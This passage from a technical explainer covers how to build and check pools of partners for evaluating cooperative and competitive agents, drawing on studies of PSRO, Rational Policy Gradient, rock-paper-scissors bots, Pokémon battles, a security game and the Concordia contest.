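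The definition of rationality can admit every policy, including sabotage. In Overcooked, a cook who blocks the plate dispenser can prevent any meal from being served. Every policy earns zero with such a cook, so every policy is a best response to it, including one that also blocks the dispenser. The definition also admits every policy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because every policy earns exactly 30 points on average against a certain partner. This partner cooperates in the first round. After that, it always cooperates if both players cooperated in the previous round and always defects if both defected. It cooperates with probability 8/9 if only the other player defected, and with probability 1/18 if only it defected. In practice, the training procedure probably keeps saboteurs out, because it gives the partner no incentive to learn sabotage.

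### What Rational Policy Gradient found

In Overcooked's Cramped Room, Lauffer and colleagues trained pairs of policies to play well with copies of themselves and badly with each other. They compared the ordinary adversarial diversity objective with their own version and with CoMeDi, an earlier attempt to prevent sabotage.

| Method | Reward with a copy of itself | Reward with the other policy |
|---|---|---|
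| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 240 | 240 |

The first two methods' policies had low cross-play rewards because they stood in front of the plate dispenser when paired with the other policy, not because they had learned incompatible ways of cooking. RPG's policies worked together perfectly, which suggests that this kitchen hardly requires a shared convention. An evaluator who relied on the low cross-play rewards would have added two sabotaging policies to the pool and mistaken the sabotage for diversity.

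RPG did find different conventions in STORM, a game that has them. Two players earn a reward for collecting coins of the same colour, and RPG trained one policy to prefer each colour. When paired, each policy first took a coin of its preferred colour, then they adapted and collected matching coins. Lauffer and colleagues also added a square that takes 0.1 points from both players for every step either player spends on it. CoMeDi's policy learned to stand there with unfamiliar partners, while RPG's policies avoided it.

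RPG can also find weaknesses in an agent that has already been trained. In the Cramped Room, an agent trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a partner that RPG found. The agent had learned to play with both cooks moving clockwise around the kitchen, and the new partner moved anticlockwise. Either direction works if both cooks use it, so the low score reveals a real weakness in the agent.

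Lauffer and colleagues tried two attacks on an agent in a version of STORM where players can't see each other's positions. The first searches for a rational partner that minimises the agent's reward. The second maximises the agent's regret by searching for a partner with which the agent does badly but another policy does well.

| How the agent was trained | Reward in training | Under the reward attack | Under the regret attack |
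|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Against a reward attacker, with RPG | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a regret attacker, with RPG | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

An ordinary attack without the rationality requirement reduced every agent's reward to zero, so it couldn't distinguish between them. The reward attack with RPG barely affected the self-play agent, but the regret attack exposed a serious weakness in it. As with the oracles in PSRO, an attack may fail more because the attacker is weak than because the agent is robust. The regret attack seems the better choice for an evaluator because it also produces a policy that does well with the new partner, which shows that the test is fair.

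All these experiments use small two-player games. RPG also needs a lot of computation to trace the manipulator's effect through the partner's learning, though Lauffer and colleagues suggest that newer methods could avoid some of it.

Rahman and colleagues argue that real teammates may sabotage, so a general method shouldn't exclude saboteurs, though they set up their own test games so that sabotage couldn't arise. For an evaluation, whether to include a saboteur depends on whether agents respond to it differently. A partner that makes every meal impossible gives all agents the same score and can be left out. One that blocks the dispenser only some of the time may show which agents work around it.

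### Partners with unusual preferences

A simpler way to get varied partners is to vary their rewards. *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit by Wang, Zhang and colleagues for testing cooperation with unfamiliar partners, gives each partner the game's normal reward plus a bonus or penalty for certain events, such as picking up a plate. The normal reward, together with limits on the size and number of these bonuses and penalties, preserves the partner's incentive to finish the task. The other player trains on the normal reward alone and becomes an approximate best response to the partner.

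Wang and colleagues then choose a small set of partners whose best responses differ as much as possible. They represent each best response by a list θᵢ of how often each event occurs. The diversity of a set is the determinant of the matrix with entries θᵢ · θⱼ, which is zero if two best responses have the same counts. Selecting partners by their own event counts produced less varied best responses, because partners that behave differently can have the same best response.

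But event counts can miss differences in timing. In Rahman and colleagues' foraging game, the six best responses collect the same three objects in different orders. If the events only record which objects the players collected, all six have identical counts, and the measure treats them as one. Doubling every count for one best response also quadruples the determinant, so it can favour partners that simply keep the other player busy.

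The toolkit also adds copies of the selected partners from earlier in training, when they and their best responses earned about half as much together. These copies give the pool some less skilled partners, which methods that search for high rewards tend to leave out.

The same approach could supply the partner that PSRO failed to find in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A partner with a large enough bonus for copying the other player's last move would learn to reciprocate, even in a pool that started from random play. But the evaluator would have to think of rewarding copying, just as someone had to think of adding tit-for-tat to the seed.

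## Scoring a tested agent with the pool, and checking the pool

Before scoring any agents, the evaluator freezes the pool so that each agent meets the same partners. The evaluator also fixes the number of matches, the weights and the measures of conduct at this stage, because choosing them after seeing the results could favour one agent. If the tested agent keeps a memory, the evaluator clears it between matches, unless the test measures learning from one match to the next.

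The matches with each partner then give at least two numbers, one for the tested agent's payoff and one for its conduct. For example, a hypothetical agent plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, where a match lasts ten rounds on average. It cooperates in 10 per cent of rounds with a constant defector and in 95 per cent with tit-for-tat. The table compares it with an agent that always defects, assuming that the first agent departs from its usual move at random.

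| | Cooperation with the defector | Cooperation with tit-for-tat | Points with the defector | Points with tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocating agent | 10% | 95% | 9 | 29.6 |
| Agent that always defects | 0% | 0% | 10 | 14 |
| Best possible reply | 0% | 100% | 10 | 30 |

If sⱼ is the agent's cooperation rate with partner j and wⱼ is that partner's weight, the agent's overall score is the weighted mean Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ. The reciprocating agent scores 0.10 if all the weight is on the defector, 0.95 if it is all on tit-for-tat, and 0.525 with equal weights. An agent that cooperates in 52.5 per cent of rounds with everyone also scores 0.525, although it doesn't adjust to its partners. The evaluator should therefore publish the score for each partner next to any average.

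An agent's lowest payoff can be a misleading measure of safety because some partners limit what any agent can earn. The reciprocating agent's lowest payoff is 9 and the constant defector's is 10, which makes constant defection look safer, but 10 is the most any agent can earn against a constant defector. The evaluator can instead measure how far each payoff falls short of what the best possible reply to that partner would earn. The largest shortfall is 1 point for the reciprocating agent and 16 for the constant defector. In a game too large for an exact best reply, the evaluator can use the highest payoff that any known policy earns against that partner, though this may understate the shortfall.

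Payoff is no substitute for measuring how an agent behaves. With a partner that always cooperates, an agent earns 50 points by always defecting and only 30 by always cooperating. An evaluator who reported only payoffs would rank the defecting agent first without telling readers that it had exploited its partner.

Rounds within a match also depend on one another, so 100 matches of ten rounds don't provide 1,000 independent observations of cooperation. The error bars should be calculated from the variation between matches.

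### Which weights to report

The meta-game between tit-for-tat and constant defection has three equilibria, which put all, none or 1/17 of the weight on tit-for-tat. The reciprocating agent's cooperation score is 0.95, 0.10 or 0.15 respectively. These weights come from the partners' payoffs against one another and don't depend on how often a deployed agent will meet each partner. If four in five of the partners it meets play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, its expected cooperation rate is 0.78, which differs from all three equilibrium scores.

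The weights also don't measure how well a partner distinguishes between tested agents. If every tested agent behaves identically with a partner, that partner can't separate them, however large its weight.

There is still a case for equilibrium weights. In *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Wellman (2024) argue that results against obviously flawed opponents should count for much less because, other things being equal, an agent is less likely to meet them. They add that an evaluator with reason to expect particular flaws should choose weights that reflect them. The argument is therefore weakest when the evaluator knows something about deployment, and an evaluator with data on likely partners should use that data to set the weights.

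An evaluator without such data can report the lowest and highest per-partner scores. Every weighted mean lies between them, so the reciprocating agent's cooperation score is between 0.10 and 0.95. The range is wide because the agent responds strongly to its partner.

### Forty-three opponents from outside

A generated pool may have blind spots that its own payoff table can't show. One way to look for them is to use opponents that other people wrote for other purposes. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) collected 43 such bots from competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. Hennes and colleagues later tested policies written by a language model against the same bots.

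Eighteen of the bots were seed entries, most of them simple. One always plays rock, one takes its throws from the digits of pi, and one plays whatever beats the opponent's previous throw. Competitors submitted the other 25. Iocaine Powder, which won the first competition, makes several predictions of the opponent's next throw. For each prediction, it considers that the opponent may have anticipated its reply. It then follows whichever strategy would have done best so far. Greenberg won the second competition by adding more predictors to this design.

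A player's return is its wins minus its losses over 1,000 throws. Lanctot and colleagues introduced the three measures that the earlier table of language-model programs called mean return, worst loss and combined score. If u(a, b) is agent a's average return against bot b, and B is the set of bots, then

population return = (1/43) Σ_b u(a, b)

within-population exploitability = max over b in B of u(b, a)

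aggregate score = population return − within-population exploitability

Subtracting the second from the first weights the average and the worst case equally, though Lanctot and colleagues say others could weight them differently. The table shows how some of the bots and learned agents did.

| Player | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
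| Iocaine Powder | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B, a language model | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Random throws | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |
| Q-learning, remembering ten throws | −0.5 | 8.6 | −9.1 |
| Deep Q-network | −194.5 | 693.1 | −887.6 |

(The paper prints an aggregate of 8.10 for Q-learning, but its formula gives −9.1, the figure that Hennes and colleagues quote.)

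PopRL is a reinforcement learner that trained partly against these bots and partly against another copy of itself. The language model had no special training. It predicted the opponent's next throw from the match so far and played the throw that beats it. The Q-learning agent and the deep Q-network each trained only against another learner of the same kind. One ended up about as good as random play. The other ended up much worse, and its results against its training partner would not have made that obvious.

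Random throws break even on average against any opponent, so their exploitability should be zero, not the reported 9.3. Lanctot and colleagues attribute the difference partly to taking the largest of many noisy averages. If each average covers 50 matches, chance alone should produce a worst average loss of about 8 points among 43 opponents. An evaluator can avoid this bias by using half the matches to find the partner that beats the agent by the most and the other half to measure the agent's loss to that partner.

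The evaluator can check a generated pool by scoring the same agents with the pool and with outsiders like these. If an agent does well with the pool and badly with one bot, the pool probably lacks a partner like that bot. The evaluator can also test the pool's own final mixture as one of the agents, as Hennes and colleagues did with the PSRO agent that lost to one bot by 423 points.

Testing against outside opponents can miss weaknesses too. The 43 bots are only partly independent, since Greenberg extends Iocaine Powder and another bot's only purpose is to beat one of the seed entries. They also play a zero-sum game, so they can't test cooperation. To check a pool for a bargaining game, an evaluator would need a similar collection of bargaining programs.

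### When the agent has trained on the pool

A tested agent that has already practised with the partners may have learned little beyond how to handle them. Lanctot and colleagues measured this effect with IMPALA, a reinforcement-learning method. An agent trained and tested against all 43 bots reached a population return of 220. When they trained on 33 bots and tested on the other ten, the average return over 50 different sets of ten fell to between 120 and 130. Almost half of the original score therefore depended on having trained against the test opponents.

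Part of the benefit came from recognising the opponent, since the network's returns rose by 11 to 16 points when it also had to guess which bot it was facing. PopRL used the same technique and trained on all 43 bots, so its aggregate of 247 isn't directly comparable with the language model's 155.

The held-out bots also play somewhat like the training bots. In a separate experiment, a neural network trained to predict the throws of 30 bots correctly predicted 55.7 per cent of throws in matches between the remaining 13, when guessing would give 33.3 per cent. What an agent learns from some of these bots therefore partly applies to the others, and the return of 120 to 130 may overstate how well it would do against an opponent from a different source.

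Familiarity with the situation can matter as much as familiarity with the partner. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play competitive Pokémon battles, in which each player brings a team of six creatures. They estimate there are about 10^139 possible teams. An agent trained with a single team won 92 of 100 matches against one trained with 30 when both used the team they had in common. With four teams that were new to both, the 30-team agent won 67 of 100. An evaluator who ran only the first test would have picked the wrong agent for unfamiliar teams.

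Testing an agent against familiar partners with new settings is a weaker test than using new partners. In *PoolFlip*, Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025) studied a security game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a computer resource. A player earns one point for each step of control, loses two for taking control, and loses one for checking who has it. Neither player sees the other's moves directly. The researchers trained defenders against five scripted attackers, such as one that strikes every four steps and one that strikes in bursts, then tested the defenders against seven attackers they had not met.

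Although the method is called Flip-PSRO, the pool stays fixed in the main experiments and only the defender changes. One version favours the attackers that are harder to beat. The defender wins a match if it controls the resource for at least a chosen share of the time.

| How training chose the attackers | Average reward, training attackers | Average reward, new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 23.2 | 14.2 |
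| Equal weights | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| Favouring hard attackers, 50% control target | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Favouring hard attackers, 70% control target | 27.4 | 20.1 |

The defender trained with the 50 per cent target earned more than twice as much against new attackers as the defender trained on attackers one after another. Equal weights alone produced most of that gain. The 70 per cent target did better than equal weights against attackers from training but worse against new ones, so a test with the training pool would have ranked those two in the wrong order.

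However, all seven new attackers are the old scripts with different timing. Cadet and colleagues report that the defenders did best when the new interval was a multiple of the four steps used in training. The defender trained on one attacker after another averaged 36.8 points against an attacker that struck every eight steps and −10.4 against one that struck every six. A stricter test would leave a whole family of attackers out of training, such as those that check before they strike.

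In a further experiment, Cadet and colleagues let the pool grow by adding earlier versions of the defender, and the defender's results against the scripted attackers got worse. The action costs were different in that experiment, so its results are hard to compare with the main ones. Flip-PSRO's main figures are evidence for training against a varied, fixed pool, but they don't show that a pool grown by PSRO prepares an agent for unfamiliar opponents.

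In the same study, two defenders ranked differently by payoff than by conduct. Against the training attackers, the defender with the 70 per cent target controlled the resource 81 per cent of the time and earned 27.4 points, while the one with the 50 per cent target controlled it 76 per cent of the time and earned 31.1. Someone who cares mainly about keeping a system available might prefer the defender with the lower reward.

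An evaluator can reduce leakage by keeping some partners private and generating new ones for each round of testing. Reporting scores separately for public and private partners helps detect leakage, because a large gap suggests that the agent has trained on the public ones. For language models, publishing a partner's source code may be enough to cause leakage, since the code can end up in training data.

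### When the agent and the pool share a training method

An agent can also benefit from partners it has never met if the same algorithm trained them and gave them similar habits. The best evidence for this comes from Li and Wellman's comparison of training methods.

They treat each method as a strategy in a meta-game. A method can produce quite different policies from one random seed to the next, so a single trained policy says little about it. Their procedure accounts for this:

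1. Train each method ten times with different seeds.
2. Play every resulting policy against every other, with 20,000 simulated matches per pairing.
3. For each method, draw ten of its runs with replacement and treat them as one mixed strategy.
4. Build the payoff table between methods, find its highest-entropy equilibrium, and compute the scores.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a million times to see how much the scores vary.

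They applied it to 17 methods, including PSRO and three simple scripts, in a negotiation game. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a set of goods. Each player values the whole set at 10 points. One version allows ten rounds with no penalty for delay, and another penalizes delay heavily.

Li and Wellman score a method by its average payoff against all 17 methods, weighted equally. They also measure its NE-regret, which is how much less it earns against the equilibrium mixture than the best method does. The two scores can rank methods differently. In the version without costs for delay, the self-play method R-NaD averaged 5.98 points, and another self-play method with search added averaged 6.09. But R-NaD's regret was 0.05, compared with 0.48 for the other method. Li and Wellman explain that success against weak strategies can distort an equal-weight average.

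They also multiply a method's payoff against the equilibrium mixture by its opponent's payoff, so the result is high only if both sides do well. The script "Tough" never accepts an offer and always demands the most it can get, while "Soft" accepts everything. Without costs for delay, Tough scored slightly higher than Soft on its own payoff alone, averaging 4.0 points against 3.8 with equal weights. The product of the two sides' payoffs was 6.6 for Tough and 27.0 for Soft.

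PSRO's regret depended on which policies represented the method. In the version where delay is heavily penalized, the final mixture had a regret of 0.49, while the newest policies alone had 0.91 and varied much more between runs. This supports keeping the whole pool instead of only its latest member.

To look for shared habits, Li and Wellman recorded which method earned the most against each method. For several methods, the top earner was often the method itself. This was true of two common forms of self-play and, to some extent, of PSRO. Li and Wellman suggest that the equilibria PSRO trains against may create this link between the players. Two methods that train against equal-weight mixtures showed little sign of the link.

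This pattern doesn't prove that a method is brittle, because a strong method can be the best reply to every opponent, including itself. R-NaD with search, which had the lowest regret in both versions, was also frequently its own best opponent.

An evaluator can measure the problem directly by building two pools with different training methods and testing an agent trained with each method on both pools. Here are some invented scores.

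| | Pool built with method 1 | Pool built with method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent trained with method 1** | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| **Agent trained with method 2** | 0.65 | 0.75 |

On each pool, the agent that shares the pool's method is ahead by 0.15. A stronger agent would lead on both pools, and an easier pool would raise both agents' scores. Neither would explain why a different agent leads on each pool, which suggests that sharing a pool's method gives an agent an advantage of about 0.15. With only one pool, the evaluator would have mistaken this advantage for skill. In practice, each cell would need several training runs, because a single seed could produce the same pattern by chance.

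### Training a partner against the tested agent

Every test so far uses existing partners. The evaluator can also freeze the tested agent and train a new partner to do well against it. This can reveal a weakness that no partner in the pool exploits.

Suppose that the tested agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row. With tit-for-tat, it always cooperates and earns 30 points, the most it can earn with that partner. With a constant defector, it cooperates for two rounds and then defects, earning 1.9 points less than the best reply. The agent does well with both, but a partner trained against it will learn to defect every other round, which the agent never punishes. That partner earns 40.5 points on average and leaves the agent with 14.2. If the partner alternates regardless of what the agent does, the agent could have earned 28.9 by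 always defecting.

Angliss and colleagues ran such attacks on the highest-rated agent for each number of training teams. After three million training steps, the attackers won about 100 per cent of their matches against each of the four agents. One of those agents had won all five of its matches against an intermediate player and some against a player who had qualified for the world championships. Its high rating and these wins did not show that an opponent could beat it almost every time, although Angliss and colleagues heard that strong players could adapt to it after enough games.

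A rating also hides cycles. Among the agents trained with a single team, one that used fictitious play beat a version that had first imitated human players by 83 matches to 17. That version beat the double-oracle agent by the same score, and the double-oracle agent beat the first agent by 62 to 38. The last result could be partly luck, since Angliss and colleagues compared many pairs, but the first two are far too lopsided for luck to explain.

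The rock-paper-scissors benchmark gives an idea of how much a fixed pool can miss. Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learners against each bot. On average, the most successful learner won by 420.3 points per match, while the most successful of the other bots won by 316.1. Even a varied pool of 43 bots therefore exposed only about three quarters of the weakness that dedicated training exposed. The true share may be lower, because stronger learners might have won by more.

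A failed attack is weak evidence that an agent is robust unless the search was good. An attacker that starts from random play may lose every match against a strong agent and never receive a reward to learn from. Angliss and colleagues therefore started their attackers from a policy that imitates human players. All four agents they attacked had started from the same policy, which may have made the attackers' task easier. An evaluator who can't use the agent's own starting point could find the same weakness much harder to reach.

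The search can also take too much computation. If an attacker needs a million matches of ten rounds each, a tested language model has to make ten million decisions. A partner that a language model writes as code may need only a few thousand matches, though it might miss weaknesses that longer training would find.

A partner whose only goal is to hurt the agent may sabotage the game, as in the kitchen experiments in the previous section. So the evaluator should report the partner's goal and what the best reply to that partner would have scored.

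These partners need a separate line in the results, because adding a partner tailored to one agent to the common pool would lower that agent's score and perhaps not its rivals' scores. It is fairer to train an attacker against each tested agent, using the same training budget, and then have every agent play all the attackers. This shows whether a weakness is specific to one agent or shared by several.

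### Whether the score measures a disposition to cooperate

No published study appears to have tested whether a pool built by PSRO measures an agent's disposition to cooperate. Studies of PSRO pools mostly report exploitability, win rates or payoffs. The closest work on cooperation uses partners that people designed.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which 25 teams submitted agents for text-based social situations, such as haggling over prices, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between two villages. Every agent ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the code around it. The organisers wrote partners that follow familiar human patterns, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating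 only if others do. Some of the final tests also used the best submissions as partners.

In games with more than two players, an evaluator has to decide how many players the tested agent controls. The contest used two arrangements. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the tested agent form the majority, which tests whether they still cooperate when a few outsiders are present. In "visitor" scenarios, the tested agent is in the minority and has to recognise and adapt to the other players' habits. An average over both could hide that an agent does well in one and badly in the other.

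The average agent scored 0.43 in the final tests, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Smith and colleagues found that agents scored lower in situations that required persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants said that their agents did much better in the public development scenarios than in the held-out ones, which suggests overfitting even though the partners were never part of a formal training run.

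An agent may get a low score of this kind because it declines an opportunity to cooperate, or because it tries to cooperate and fails, since it can't persuade the others or loses track of the task. Smith and colleagues report that the language model sometimes produced output irrelevant to the contest. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator can add partners with which cooperation takes no skill, such as one that proposes a fair deal the agent only has to accept. If the agent refuses even that, lack of skill is a less likely explanation.

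To test a PSRO pool directly, researchers could take a few dozen agents built in different ways and measure how often each one cooperates with three groups of partners: the PSRO pool, a hand-written pool of the same size, and a group that neither pool's designers had seen, ideally including people. The PSRO pool would pass if its scores predicted cooperation with the third group better than the hand-written pool's scores did. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a pool grown from a random policy would probably fail this test, because it may contain no partner that rewards cooperation.
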